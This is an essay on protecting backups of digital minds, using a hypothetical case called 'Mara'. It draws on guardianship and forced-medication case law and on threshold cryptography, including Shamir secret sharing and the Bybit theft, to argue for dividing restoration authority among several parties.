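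Australian inquiries have found different faults. In a 2021 review, Queensland's Public Advocate criticised the state's public trustee for its complicated fees, their effect on people with modest savings, and its conflicts of interest in investing clients' money. A Tasmanian review that year criticised the public trustee there for not consulting enough with the people it represented. Laws in several states also restricted naming people under guardianship or financial administration, so clients could not always complain openly to journalists. Legislators meant to protect privacy, but the laws also shielded the agencies from scrutiny. In 2023, a national royal commission on disability recommended relaxing them.

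This record weakens the claim that a public body is accountable because it is public. It doesn't show that the state is worse than private and family guardians, who also abuse their positions. A stored mind cannot complain at all, so the agency that holds it should be funded by general taxation instead of fees, publish how many restorations it grants and refuses, and let any running mind speak openly about its own case.

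### What a government could do with earlier selves

A government that backed up every digital citizen would hold copies of its opponents from before they turned against it. Suppose Mara joins an opposition movement in June and the public archive holds a copy of her from March. If officials replace her with that copy, the restored Mara will sincerely support the government, remember nothing of what turned her against it, and go back to work. A prisoner can smuggle out letters and an execution can create a martyr, but the restored Mara, the person best placed to complain, would tell reporters that she was happy.

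Bostrom and Shulman list coercion by governments to instil loyalty among the dangers of easily altered minds. Reversion would need less skill than they may have had in mind, because officials would only have to find an earlier copy that was already loyal, without knowing how to engineer loyalty. They could do this even to someone who had never edited her own mind and had simply changed her opinion.

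The government might rarely have to carry out the threat, because a few public cases could persuade other citizens to avoid the books and friends that might change their views. Officials could also threaten to run the stored copy in a prison unless the current Mara gave up her campaign.

Questioning a backup could begin more innocently, with the courtroom use of archived copies that Hanson suggests. Suppose a client accuses Mara of knowingly selling him faulty work the week before her edit. Her backup's memories of that week are fresh, so a judge lets both sides question it for an hour, and its answers clear her. Prosecutors then ask to do the same in a murder case. Later the police want to question backups before charging anyone, and then to ask them about their friends. Each request extends a practice courts have already accepted, and together they would let the police interrogate people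 without their knowledge.

Repeated restarts also make a false confession more likely. If one attempt has a chance $p$ of producing one, and each of $n$ attempts uses a different enough approach to count as independent, the chance of at least one false confession is

$$P = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each copy restored from a backup has a 2% chance of confessing under interrogation, and the state interrogates 100 such copies separately, the chance that at least one confesses is about 87%. The prosecutor could play the court only the recording of a copy that confessed, and that copy would truthfully say that nobody had questioned it before.

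It is also unclear whose evidence this would be. If the copy is Mara, forcing it to answer looks like forcing her to testify against herself. If it is a different person, she may have no right to stop it from testifying, and if it is only a file, the police may need only a search warrant. A government could choose whichever description suited it. A legislature that allowed such evidence should require the copy's consent, give it a lawyer, allow only one recorded session, and make the custodian disclose every time anyone had run the file.

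### Deprogramming in California

Parents in California persuaded a judge to let them attempt something close to coerced reversion on human adults. In *Katz v. Superior Court* (1977), five members of the Unification Church, all over 21, asked the state's Court of Appeal to overturn orders that made their parents their temporary conservators. The parents wanted to have them "deprogrammed", which meant confining them while former members and others tried to argue them out of their beliefs. The law allowed a conservatorship for anyone "likely to be deceived or imposed upon by artful or designing persons".

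Mara's former partner could have given much of the parents' evidence. One father said that his daughter, once curious and critical, had become childlike and cared about almost nothing except the movement, though he agreed that she looked healthy. A psychiatrist who had spent about 75 minutes with each member reported that their emotions were blunted and that they had lost their "inner sense of authority", but he conceded that the daughter had no standard psychiatric diagnosis. The members' own experts found nothing wrong with any of them.

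A former member described something like a self-protecting edit. He said he would never have left freely, because the group had taught him to treat every doubt as his own failing. He got out only after a conservatorship and counselling, and was glad of it. His account was the parents' best evidence, but a restored Mara would probably be glad too, whether or not the edit had been good for her.

After more than two weeks of hearings, the trial judge granted all five orders, saying he "could see the love here of a parent for his child" and did not need to go beyond that. The appeal court quickly barred the parents from having anyone try to change the members' beliefs while it considered the case. Even so, three of the five recanted and consented to their conservatorships within about two and a half weeks of the orders. Lawyers for the first of them said they couldn't tell whether she had done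 so freely. She may have recovered her own judgment, or her parents' influence may have replaced the church's.

The California Court of Appeal set aside the orders against the remaining two. It accepted that the legal test might have some meaning when a person loses property, because a court can measure the loss, but found it too vague for beliefs. Advertisers and salespeople use artful persuasion on everyone, and courts have no agreed religious truth by which to judge whether someone was deceived. The court also held that the orders violated the members' religious freedom. The state could force treatment on an adult in their position only by following the procedures of mental health law, and only if the person was "gravely disabled", meaning unable to provide for basic needs such as food, clothing or shelter. The court wrote that accepting less would "license kidnaping for the purpose of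 thought control".

A law on reversion could copy this limit by defining the required impairment as a loss of abilities and excluding a mind's new values as evidence of it. A digital mind's basic needs are hardware, electricity and protection from intruders, and Mara arranges all of these for herself. The law should also give no weight to the petitioner's love for Mara's earlier self, and very little to the gratitude of minds that courts have already restored.

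### Forced medication

American courts let officials alter some people's minds by force. In *Washington v. Harper* (1990), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a prison policy that let staff give antipsychotic drugs to Walter Harper, a prisoner with a serious mental illness, over his objection. The policy allowed this only if a prisoner had a mental disorder and was either gravely disabled or likely to cause serious harm. A psychiatrist, a psychologist and a prison official, none of them currently treating him, first had to hold a hearing. He was entitled to 24 hours' notice, during which staff could not medicate him, and could bring witnesses, question the staff and have the help of an independent lay adviser. The policy also required regular reviews. The Court added that treatment must be in the prisoner's medical interest, and held that he had no right to a hearing before a judge.

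Having an outsider review the decision may add less protection than it seems. A footnote to the ruling cites two studies. In one, an independent doctor in Oregon agreed to forced treatment in 95% of cases. In the other, an independent psychiatrist in Ohio endorsed every recommendation from the hospital's internal reviewer. Internal reviewers in Ohio and Minnesota approved 75% and 67% of cases. Doctors may have proposed forced treatment mostly when it was justified, or the outside reviewers may have deferred to them. But if 20 of every 100 requests were mistaken, a reviewer who refused only five would still approve at least 15 mistaken ones. A court that hears requests for reversion should appoint someone to argue against each one and publish how often it refuses.

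Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in dissent that forcing drugs on someone to alter their will and mind is "a deprivation of liberty in the most literal and fundamental sense". He considered the prison's committee biased and thought the policy let staff medicate inmates to keep order without showing any benefit to their health. His argument applies even more strongly to coerced reversion, which would replace a whole mind.

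Stevens also cited congressional hearings on the abuse of psychiatry in the Soviet Union, where doctors confined dissidents in mental hospitals and treated a wish to reform society as a possible symptom of schizophrenia. In 1969 a panel in Tashkent found the dissident general Petro Grigorenko sane. The authorities then sent him to a Moscow institute, whose doctors found him ill, and held him until 1974. American psychiatrists who examined him after he left the country found no mental illness. If the Soviet state could have restored a backup of Grigorenko from ten years earlier, when he was still loyal, the American psychiatrists would have had no dissident to examine. A government should not be able to choose the examiner for a reversion, or to ask for a second opinion merely because it dislikes the first.

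Governments may also want to change a mind for their own purposes. In *Sell v. United States* (2003), prosecutors wanted to medicate Charles Sell so that he would be fit to stand trial for fraud and attempted murder. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a judge may allow this only after finding that the government has an important interest at stake, that the drugs are likely to make the defendant competent without making the trial unfair, that less intrusive treatments would probably not work as well, and that the drugs are medically appropriate for him. The judge should ordinarily first ask whether the government has sought to treat him on other grounds, such as danger to others or to his own health, because medical experts can answer those questions more easily.

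The Court set aside the order against Sell. A prosecutor might want the old Mara because she would make a better witness or could stand trial, and *Sell* suggests asking whether anything else would serve that purpose. Interviewing the current Mara, who remembers everything, would usually be enough. The Court also told the government to base any new request on Sell's current condition. Likewise, an assessment of Mara made in the month after her edit would be out of date two years later.

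The U.S. Supreme Court let Sell appeal the order to medicate him before his trial because, it wrote, "He cannot undo that harm even if he is acquitted." Three dissenting justices would have made him wait until after a conviction, when a court could overturn the verdict if the medication had been unlawful. An edited Mara could not wait, because if the state had already replaced her and kept no copy, winning her appeal could not bring her back. A court should therefore hear every appeal before any replacement, and require the custodian to save her current state even if she loses.

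### An order to a private custodian

A government doesn't need to keep backups itself if it can order a private custodian to open them. In January 2025 the British Home Office served Apple with a secret "technical capability notice". Computer Weekly's *Home Office ‘backdoor’ seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users’ data* reports, based on facts a court assumed for the purposes of the case, that the notice required Apple to maintain a way to disclose data from its cloud backup service for users anywhere in the world. Officials would still need a warrant against a particular target, so the notice did not allow mass surveillance, but one warrant could cover many people within a single investigation.

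Under Apple's optional Advanced Data Protection service, only users can decrypt their backups. In February 2025, Apple stopped offering it to new British users. IBTimes UK's *Apple Fights Secret UK Government Backdoor Order* explains that without the service, Apple keeps the encryption keys to those backups and can answer valid legal requests for the data. Apple maintains that it has never built a backdoor, but because of the government's order, British users lost the option of a custodian that could not read their files.

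Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor* reports that the Home Office issued a new order limited to British users after American officials objected, and that a tribunal dismissed Apple's first legal claim in October 2025 because circumstances had changed. Apple filed another complaint in July 2026. On 19 November 2026 (the date given in Rebel News' *Tribunal tells Home Office it can no longer hide its secret Apple*, 2026), the tribunal ruled that the Home Office must admit that it served a notice. The government need not withdraw the notice, and the final hearing is due in 2027, according to TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order*.

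The tribunal has not yet decided whether the order is lawful. According to Digitec's *iCloud backdoor*, Apple argues, among other things, that the law does not let the government dictate which security features a company offers its customers. The tribunal will hear part of the case in closed session, where a lawyer will represent the claimants in their absence.

The Home Office says it needs access to protect national security and fight crime. A state that protects digital minds would have a similar reason to want it, because someone could hide an enslaved copy in a vault that no court could open. But disclosing a mind's backup gives the police far more than a set of messages, since they could run the file and question it. A warrant to search a vault should not permit them to run anything in it. Keeping Mara's key in another country would also leave her custodian with no usable copy to hand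 over. If a court must keep an order secret at first, the secrecy should end on a fixed date so that she can challenge what officials did.

### Helping a mind that an edit has harmed

Rules this strict could leave an injured mind without help. Suppose Mara's edit had also destroyed her ability to plan, and she had stopped paying for the hardware that runs her. She would then be gravely disabled in much the sense that *Katz* required. A court could have someone pay her bills while an expert examined her, and then have engineers repair the missing ability if they could isolate it. If they couldn't, the court could have the backup run alongside her to advise on her care. It would replace her with the backup only as a last resort, and only after her current state had been saved.

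A court can also act against whoever caused a bad edit. In *Molko v. Holy Spirit Assn* (1988), two former members of the Unification Church, David Molko and Tracy Leal, sued it for fraud over how it had recruited them. Lower courts dismissed the suit as an intrusion on religious freedom. The California Supreme Court let former members sue over deceptive recruiting but continued to protect the church's beliefs, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *Church Can Be Sued on Recruiting*. A company that tricked Mara into giving up her ambition could similarly owe her damages, which she could spend on getting it back. If she were content without it, she would not want to sue, but a public regulator could prosecute the company without changing anything in her mind.

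A state that follows *Katz* will leave alone a mind that chose its own edit and can look after itself, even if that mind cannot see that the edit was a mistake. Some bad edits will therefore be permanent. This is a real harm, but a government with the power to correct those edits would also have the power to decide which contented citizens were mistaken.

Unlike the church members, Mara left an instruction. A public custodian that enforced it would use authority she had granted, which is much safer than letting the custodian invent its own. But the instruction sets no standard for deciding whether she can still judge her edit. If a court filled that gap with the former partner's view of who Mara really is, it would repeat the trial judge's mistake in *Katz*.

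The court should therefore refuse the partner's request to restore her. Mara supports herself and endangers nobody, and no one has yet tried anything less drastic. Her instruction still shows that she wanted somebody to check, which gives the court a good reason to order one examination by an expert whom neither the partner nor the government selects. During the examination, the public custodian would keep the backup and allow nobody, including the police, to run it.

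## The case for dividing restoration authority among several parties

Mara's edited self, her trustee, her sisters and the state could each misuse sole control of her backup. If she can't trust any of them with that control, she can require several of them to approve any restoration.

She then needs enough custodians to be honest and careful at the same time, rather than one who is reliable in every situation. This is more likely if they have different interests. A bribe that tempts a storage firm may not tempt her sister, and an extortionist gains little by threatening someone who can't open the file alone. Cryptographers have worked on the technical side of this problem for almost fifty years, but mostly to protect keys, money and votes, so applying their methods to a stored mind is an analogy.

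### How to share a secret

Mara encrypts her backup and wants to divide the key among several holders. Cutting the key into pieces would work badly, because each piece would reveal part of it and losing any piece would leave it incomplete.

*How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) begins with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that can be opened only when at least six of them are present. With ordinary padlocks they would need 462 locks, one to keep out each possible group of five, and each scientist would carry 252 keys.

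Shamir's solution relies on the fact that two points determine a straight line, while many different lines pass through one point. Suppose Mara's key is 5 and she wants any two of three holders to be able to recover it. She works with remainders modulo 17 and chooses a slope at random. If the slope is 3, her line is

$$f(x) = 5 + 3x \pmod{17}.$$

She gives the three holders the line's values at $x = 1$, $2$ and $3$, which are 8, 11 and 14, and then erases the key and the slope.

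Any two holders can follow the line back to $x = 0$, where its value is the key. Holders 1 and 2 see that the line rises by 3 between their points, so one step back from 8 gives 5. Holders 2 and 3 find the same slope and take two steps back from 11 to reach 5. Holders 1 and 3 see a rise of 6 over two steps, which gives the same slope and key.

Holder 1, acting alone, knows only that the line has the value 8 at $x = 1$. If the key were 0, the slope would be 8. If the key were 12, the slope would be 13, because $12 + 13 = 25$, which leaves a remainder of 8 when divided by 17. Each of the 17 possible keys fits exactly one slope, and Mara chose the slope at random, so all 17 keys are still equally likely. Even unlimited computing power would not help holder 1 choose between them.

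A real key needs a far larger prime number than 17. To require $k$ holders instead of two, Mara would use a random curve,

$$q(x) = a_0 + a_1x + \cdots + a_{k-1}x^{k-1} \pmod p,$$

where $a_0$ is the key. Any $k$ points determine the curve, but $k-1$ points leave every key equally likely. Shamir also showed how to give some people more weight. If a company's cheques need three shares, it can give its president three, each vice-president two and each executive one. Mara could likewise give her trustee two shares, although thieves would then have more reason to target the trustee.

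### How many holders to require

Shamir warned that giving every member of a group a veto can paralyse it. The number of holders required also determines whether Mara is more likely to lose her backup or have it stolen. Suppose each holder independently has a 5% chance of losing their share. If all three must take part, a single loss makes the backup unreadable, and the chance of that is

$$1 - 0.95^3 = 14.3\%.$$

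If any two are enough, the holders lose the key only when at least two shares disappear:

$$3(0.05^2)(0.95) + 0.05^3 = 0.7\%.$$

Suppose each holder also has a 5% chance of being corrupt. Thieves would succeed 0.01% of the time if they needed all three holders, and 0.7% of the time if they needed only two.

| Holders required | Chance of losing the key | Chance of capture |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 5% |
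| 3 of 3 | 14.3% | 0.01% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Requiring all three holders to agree makes capture much rarer, but it also makes Mara nearly three times as likely to lose her backup as if she had trusted one person. Requiring three of five holders instead of two of three reduces both dangers. These figures assume that the holders fail independently, which may not be true if they are copies of one mind.

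### An election nobody could count

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) required all three members of its election committee to take part in decrypting the result of its 2025 election, as each held part of the key. The association's members were electing directors and officers (IACR, 2025), and they voted through Helios, an open-source system that encrypts ballots.

Voting closed on 16 November. Two of the trustees uploaded their part of the decryption, but the third, Moti Yung, had lost his private key. The association called this "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" (Turner, *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*). Nobody could decrypt or verify the result, so the association cancelled the election and opened a new one on 21 November, with the same candidates and electoral roll. It also changed the rule so that any two of the three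 trustees could decrypt the result, and promised clearer written procedures. Yung resigned as a trustee, and the association replaced him.

The old rule prevented any two trustees from secretly reading the votes. According to heise online's *WTF*, the cryptographers seem to have considered such collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out. *REACTIVE*, a paper on election trustees by Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira, describes a simple remedy in which three trustees sit around a table and each gives a copy of their key to the person on their left. Any two trustees together then have all three keys.

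The IACR could ask its members to vote again, but if Mara's holders lost her key, the edited Mara could not make another copy of her earlier mind.

### Splitting the key or splitting the approval

Mara could keep the key whole, instead of dividing it, inside a device that uses it only when enough people approve. Estonia's early internet voting system kept a single key in a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant computer for guarding keys, which decrypted the ballots after enough officials had inserted their "cryptosticks". This design makes it easier to replace an official's lost credentials, but anyone who extracts the key can use it without anyone's approval.

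Dividing the key removes that single target, but only until the holders combine their shares. Whoever owns the computer that combines them could then keep a copy of the key and run the backup again without asking anyone.

Threshold decryption lets the holders use the key without ever rebuilding it. In the small example, the key equals twice holder 1's share minus holder 2's share, since $2 \times 8 - 11 = 5$. Suppose that decrypting the file requires raising a published number $c$ to the power of the key. Holder 1 calculates $c^8$, holder 2 calculates $c^{11}$, and anyone can combine the results:

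$$\frac{(c^8)^2}{c^{11}} = c^5.$$

With numbers of realistic size, nobody could feasibly work out either share from these results, so the two holders can decrypt one file without giving anyone the means to decrypt another later.

But threshold decryption cannot stop whoever receives the decrypted Mara from copying her, so an agreement to consult her for an hour would depend on the recipient's promise to delete her afterwards. The holders could reduce this risk by sending their results only to a secure enclave, a protected part of a processor that can produce a signed record of the program it ran. The program would decrypt Mara, run her for an hour, send out her answers and erase her.

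Benaloh and colleagues propose using enclaves to manage election keys but acknowledge that enclaves have weaknesses. Attackers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from enclaves by observing side effects of their calculations. Hardware security modules have stronger physical protection, but they cost more and are harder to operate. If an enclave saves its state to survive a power cut, an attacker can return it to an earlier state and use a key without leaving a record. This rollback attack could turn Mara's one authorised hour into a hundred. Using devices from several manufacturers would help, because an attacker would need to defeat more than one design.

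### Keeping the shares correct and secret

Mara could make a mistake when she hands out the shares, and the holders might discover it only when they needed the key. Verifiable secret sharing lets them check immediately. In a method devised by the cryptographer Paul Feldman, Mara publishes disguised versions of the key and the slope. In the small example she could publish $13^5$ and $13^3$ modulo 103, which are 81 and 34. Holder 1, whose share is 8, then checks that

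$$13^8 \equiv 81 \times 34 \equiv 76 \pmod{103}.$$

If Mara had sent a 9 by mistake, the left side would be 61 and the check would fail. Anyone could work out the key from numbers this small, but doing so is impractical at realistic sizes. The check shows only that the shares are consistent with each other, so Mara still has to confirm that the key opens a working backup.

If the shares never change, a thief also has years to collect enough of them to rebuild the key. Shamir pointed out in 1979 that issuing new shares of the same key would make old stolen ones useless. *Proactive Secret Sharing*, a 1995 paper by Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues, described how the holders could replace their shares together without rebuilding the key.

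The holders add a random line whose value at $x = 0$ is zero, so the key stays the same. If they add $4x$ to Mara's line, it becomes $5 + 7x$, and the shares change from 8, 11 and 14 to 12, 2 and 9. A thief who stole holder 1's old share, 8, and now steals holder 2's new share, 2, would calculate the wrong key, 14. In the full method, each holder contributes part of the random line so none of them controls the change. They all erase their old shares.

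In an example from Herzberg and colleagues, a secret must last five years, and renewing the shares weekly gives a thief only one week to collect enough of them. A thief running at 1,000 times human speed would still experience that week as about 19 years, so Mara's holders might have to renew more often. The method also assumes that attackers control fewer than half the holders in any period. *On Proactive Verifiable Secret Sharing Schemes* (Nikov, Nikova and Preneel, 2007) later described attacks on some renewal techniques, so the holders would need to choose theirs carefully.

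Dividing a key among several parties doesn't protect a backup if someone breaks the encryption around the file. In November 2026, 21 cryptographers formed a group to advise on disclosing and responding to such breaks, amid speculation that AI systems might find them. The Block's *Leading cryptography researchers launch group for disclosing cryptographic breaks* (2026) quotes one member, Vinod Vaikuntanathan, calling some of the speculation "flat out wrong". But Anthropic had already used an AI model to find an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme that its designers later withdrew.

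Mara could avoid relying on encryption by dividing the whole backup with Shamir's method, since its secrecy doesn't depend on any calculation being difficult. But each share would be as large as the backup, and *Using Byzantine Quorum Systems to Manage Confidential Data* explains that renewing shares takes a lot of computation and communication when the data are large. Dividing only the encryption key would keep the shares small and make them much easier to renew, but a thief who copies the encrypted file can keep it until someone breaks the cipher.

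NIST is still collecting designs for threshold cryptography. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) sets out a process of previews, full submissions and public analysis. Each full submission must include a technical specification, open-source code and test results. By November 2026, NIST (2026) had listed 60 previews from three rounds, including a threshold version of HAWK, but had not confirmed the deadlines for full submissions. NIST's eventual report may recommend next steps, so a standard that Mara's holders could adopt is probably some way off.

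### The Bybit theft

On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit without stealing enough keys to approve the transfer themselves. Three of six authorised people had to sign each transaction. The signers were using a web page from a supplier called Safe to move funds out of a cold wallet, which stays offline for safety.

The Block's *Lazarus appears to compromise Safe developer machine* reports that, according to investigators, North Korea's Lazarus Group had apparently broken into a Safe developer's computer and added a malicious script to the page the signers saw. The page showed them a routine internal transfer while the script substituted a different transaction. NCC Group's *In Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* explains that by approving it, the signers gave the attackers control of the wallet. Investigators found that someone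 had removed the script from Safe's files two minutes after the theft, according to Sikder (2025), in *Bybit $1.4 Billion Breach Linked to Safe Wallet Vulnerability, Investigation Finds*.

Ben Zhou, Bybit's chief executive, was the last of the three to sign. Cyfrin's *Case Study Bybit Hack* reports that he checked the web address and the destination on the page, and both looked correct. He also had the transaction details on a separate hardware device, but admitted that he "didn't check fully". He received an emergency call thirty minutes after he signed.

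The requirement for three signatures worked as designed, but the signers all approved something they did not understand. Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) points out that they all used the same compromised page. A fourth signer using that page would probably have made no difference.

Benaloh and colleagues found a similar lack of independence among election trustees. In Franklin County, Idaho, in 2022, ordinary citizens held the keys to an election with 113 ballots. Officials gave them devices with the software already installed, and the election administrator kept the devices and spare copies of the keys in safes. The trustees could operate the devices but had little way of knowing what the software did.

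Mara's holders could face the same problem if their screens showed "consult for one hour" while the request authorised her replacement. Each holder should read the request on their own device, with software from a different supplier, and phone at least one other holder before approving it. The hardware should also wait before carrying out anything drastic, since a day's delay might have let Bybit's signers cancel the transfer after the emergency call.

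### Seven holders for Mara

The number of holders needed to open a backup also determines how few can destroy it. If any $k$ of $n$ holders can decrypt the file, it becomes unreadable once fewer than $k$ shares remain. The number of holders who can destroy it by erasing their shares is therefore

$$d = n-k+1.$$

If Mara chose five holders and required four of them to open the backup, any two could destroy it. To make sure that opening it and destroying it each take at least four people, she needs seven holders.

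She might give shares to her edited self, one of her unedited sisters, her trustee, an escrow firm, a public guardian, an advocate for the stored Mara, and a charity that represents digital minds. Her former partner would not hold one. Three other firms would each store a copy of the encrypted file, so that no firm could delete the only copy.

The shares alone can't set a different threshold for each power, because four people who can decrypt Mara for a consultation can also decrypt her to replace her edited self. Mara therefore keeps the shares inside secure hardware, which counts signed approvals and applies these rules:

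| Power | Approvals | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Consult the backup | 4 of 7 | One recorded hour, with the advocate present |
| Run it beside the edited Mara | 5 of 7 | Enough money to support both |
| Replace the edited Mara against her will | 5 of the other 6 | A court's permission, a saved copy of the edited Mara and a 30-day wait |
| Delete the backup | 6 of 7, including the advocate | A one-year wait |

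Consulting has the lowest threshold because it changes neither the edited Mara nor the backup. Replacement needs five approvals instead of all six because a unanimous rule would let one lost credential block it. If each of the six parties had a 5% chance of losing their credential, replacement would be blocked 26.5% of the time under a unanimous rule. With five approvals required, the chance falls to 3.3%, and the hardware's operators could reduce it further by reissuing lost credentials.

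The higher thresholds depend on the hardware that enforces them. Four holders who extracted their shares could rebuild the key and ignore every rule in the table, and four who destroyed their devices could delete the backup without the advocate's consent. Mara's deed should make both acts unlawful, but four people acting in secret might do them anyway.

### Collusion and deadlock

If each holder independently has a 5% chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least four of the seven are corrupt is about 0.02%. But holders who work together for years may not stay independent. They might become friends, hire the same lawyer or come to rely on the same donor. Mara could have them replace one member every few years and renew the shares, so that the departing member's share no longer works.

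She could also keep the holders from knowing one another's names, which would make a conspiracy harder to organise, but then they could not call each other to compare what their screens showed. Given what happened at Bybit, being able to call is probably worth more than secrecy, provided that the holders record their discussions.

Honest holders can still fail to reach a decision. Suppose Mara's edit was a mistake, and each of the other six holders has an independent 70% chance of recognising this. They will reach the required five approvals only 42% of the time, so the mistaken edit will stand 58% of the time. Requiring only four approvals would raise the chance of correcting it to 74%. But if the edit was good, and each holder has an independent 30% chance of wrongly condemning it, the same change would raise the chance of a wrongful replacement from 1.1% to 7%.

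Mara also has to decide what happens if the holders can't agree. Under her rules, the edited Mara goes on living and the backup stays in storage, so the holders can still change their minds. This default favours the edited Mara, but it is better than deleting the backup or replacing the edited Mara with it, either of which could end a mind just because seven people failed to agree.

The arithmetic can show how often each rule would produce each error, but not which error is worse or what the holders should be trying to judge. If her former partner's request reached the holders, Mara's sister might approve it because the Mara who made the backup would have hated a quiet life. The guardian might refuse because the edited Mara is well. The trustee might decide by the purpose written in the deed, and the advocate by what the stored Mara would want now. The hardware would count their votes together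 even though each holder had answered a different question.

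## Whose judgment the custodian should follow

Mara's holders can't usefully vote until they agree on what they are judging. Law and medicine offer three standards. Under best interests, the custodian chooses what is best for Mara overall. Under substituted judgment, the custodian decides as Mara would have if she were able. Under supported decision-making, the custodian helps Mara make and express her own decision, then follows it.

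*A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* describes the usual order of standards for a surrogate, the person who decides for a patient who no longer can. The surrogate follows an advance directive if there is one and otherwise uses substituted judgment, or the patient's best interests when little is known about what the patient wanted. Mara left a directive, but it depends on whether she can still judge her edit, and she insists that she can.

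| Standard | Question for the custodian | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Best interests | Which outcome would be better for her? | Leave her alone, unless an examination finds damage |
| Substituted judgment | What would the Mara who made the backup choose, knowing what has happened since? | Unknown until someone asks her |
| Supported decision-making | What does the edited Mara want, once she has the records and help she needs? | Probably to stay as she is |

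### Best interests

The best reason to put the edited Mara's welfare first is that she will have to live with the decision or will cease to exist because of it. A custodian can judge her welfare by her friendships, her work and how she copes with trouble, without guessing what an earlier Mara would have thought. This standard also works for a mind that left no instruction.

Its weakness is that someone has to decide what a good life is, and Mara's edit changed something that views of a good life disagree about. If a good life consists of being satisfied, the edited Mara is doing well, as she would be after any self-protecting edit. If it requires achievement, she is doing badly even if nothing went wrong.

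England's Mental Capacity Act 2005 is meant to limit the influence of the decision-maker's own opinions. Anyone deciding in a person's best interests must consider that person's past and present wishes, feelings, beliefs and values. The Act has no rule for which should prevail when past and present conflict.

The Act also applies only to people who lack capacity. It presumes that adults have capacity, requires others to try all practicable help before treating someone as lacking it, and doesn't let them infer incapacity merely from an unwise choice. A person lacks capacity if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. The edited Mara can plainly understand, remember and explain what she gave up, so her former partner would have to argue that she can't use or weigh that information.

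Giving ambition little weight is different from being unable to weigh it. An examiner could explore which is true of Mara by asking whether she would reconsider if the quiet life had left her without any friends, or if she learned that the edit had also dulled her curiosity. If some discovery could change her mind, she is still weighing reasons. Her partner has a stronger case if nothing imaginable could change it.

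### Supported decision-making

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities gives disabled people legal capacity on an equal basis with others and requires states to provide the support they need to use it. In General Comment No. 1 (2014), the committee that monitors the convention interpreted this as a duty to replace substitute decision-making with support. The committee also rejected using assessments of mental capacity to take away legal capacity. It said that if nobody can find out what a person wants after significant effort, others should act on the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences instead of their best interests.

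The case of Sharon Kowalski, who suffered severe brain injuries in a car crash in 1983, shows why this view is attractive. Her father became her guardian and, with a court's approval, ended visits from Karen Thompson, the partner she had lived with. In 1986 the Minnesota Court of Appeals said Sharon had the mental capacity of a child of four to six and often gave inconsistent responses. Specialists later evaluated her for four months and reported that she could make rational choices in many areas and consistently wanted to go home to Thompson, so either she had improved or nobody had asked her carefully enough before.

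When her father stepped down, the trial judge still found that Sharon couldn't express a reliable preference, and he appointed a family friend he considered neutral. The Minnesota Court of Appeals, in *In Re Guardianship of Kowalski* (1991), reversed and made Thompson guardian. It called Sharon's preference a significant factor, and held that a court could deny the choice of a ward with sufficient capacity only if it was against her best interests. The court also found no legal requirement for a neutral guardian. The statute favoured someone who knew the ward well and was committed to her welfare, but the friend rarely visited Sharon and spoke to her parents every week.

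Sharon's disability was far greater than anything Mara's partner alleges, so a court that listened to Sharon should listen to the edited Mara too. But Sharon wanted the same home after the crash as she had chosen before it, so the judges never had to choose between an earlier and a later self. The case would have been much closer to Mara's if Sharon had asked never to see Thompson again.

A supporter might go through Mara's old instruction with her, show her what she used to hope for, and arrange for her to talk to a sister who still has that ambition. Mara would then have time to think without her former partner in the room. This requires little and harms nobody, which is a good reason to try it first.

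Research on support gives limited guidance about how well it would work. In *Supported Decision-Making Interventions in Mental Healthcare*, Francis, Hazelton and Wilson (2024) reviewed 140 articles about helping patients take part in planning their treatment. Of 13 studies that measured general psychiatric symptoms, eight found significant improvements. Three studies found that depression improved after the intervention, but the six with a control group found no significant difference between groups. Only one of seven controlled studies of quality of life found an advantage. The studies' methods varied too much for Francis and colleagues to combine the results into one estimate.

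These studies measured outcomes such as symptoms, hospital admissions and suicide attempts, but a custodian would want to know whether support helps people notice that a change in their own values was a mistake. If Mara's edit removed everything that could make her regret it, even the most patient supporter might only help her explain her contentment more clearly.

### Binding a later self

Critics of General Comment No. 1 argue that following a person's present wishes can betray that person. Some people with bipolar disorder refuse treatment during an episode and regret it afterwards. A self-binding directive lets them instruct clinicians, while they are well, to overrule a later refusal. *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives* (van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues, 2023) reports that Dutch law has provided for such directives since 2008.

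Gergel, Das and colleagues (2021), in *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, studied a survey that the charity Bipolar UK sent to its mailing list. Of the 932 people with bipolar disorder who completed it, 77% endorsed self-binding directives. Among the 565 who gave usable reasons, 82% endorsed the directives, and most of these supporters said that illness distorted their thinking. Another 12% rejected them, and 40% of these opponents said their thinking when unwell was still valid.

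Gergel and colleagues offer this as a challenge to the UN committee, since many of the people it wants to protect from involuntary treatment would like to arrange such treatment for themselves. The support may be overstated, because only 5.6% of those who received the questionnaire completed it, and the question began by saying that some people think such a statement is a good idea. But many of the supporters knew from experience what they were endorsing, since 36% had been involuntarily detained, compared with 25% of the opponents.

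Mara's instruction resembles a self-binding directive, and she deserves some credit for planning ahead. But her instruction is weaker for two reasons. A patient who has had several episodes of illness knows from experience how they think when ill, while Mara had never lived without ambition. An episode also usually ends, and the recovered patient can then say whether the doctors were right to intervene. Mara's edit has no natural end, and if she were restored, her gratitude would be weak evidence that restoring her was right.

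### How well other people can guess

An advantage of substituted judgment is that it relies on the person's own values. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates it into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others should make the same decision. Mara's trustee may struggle to work out what the ambitious Mara would choose. Even if the trustee could, someone would still have to explain why that choice should govern the life of the edited Mara, who can speak for herself.

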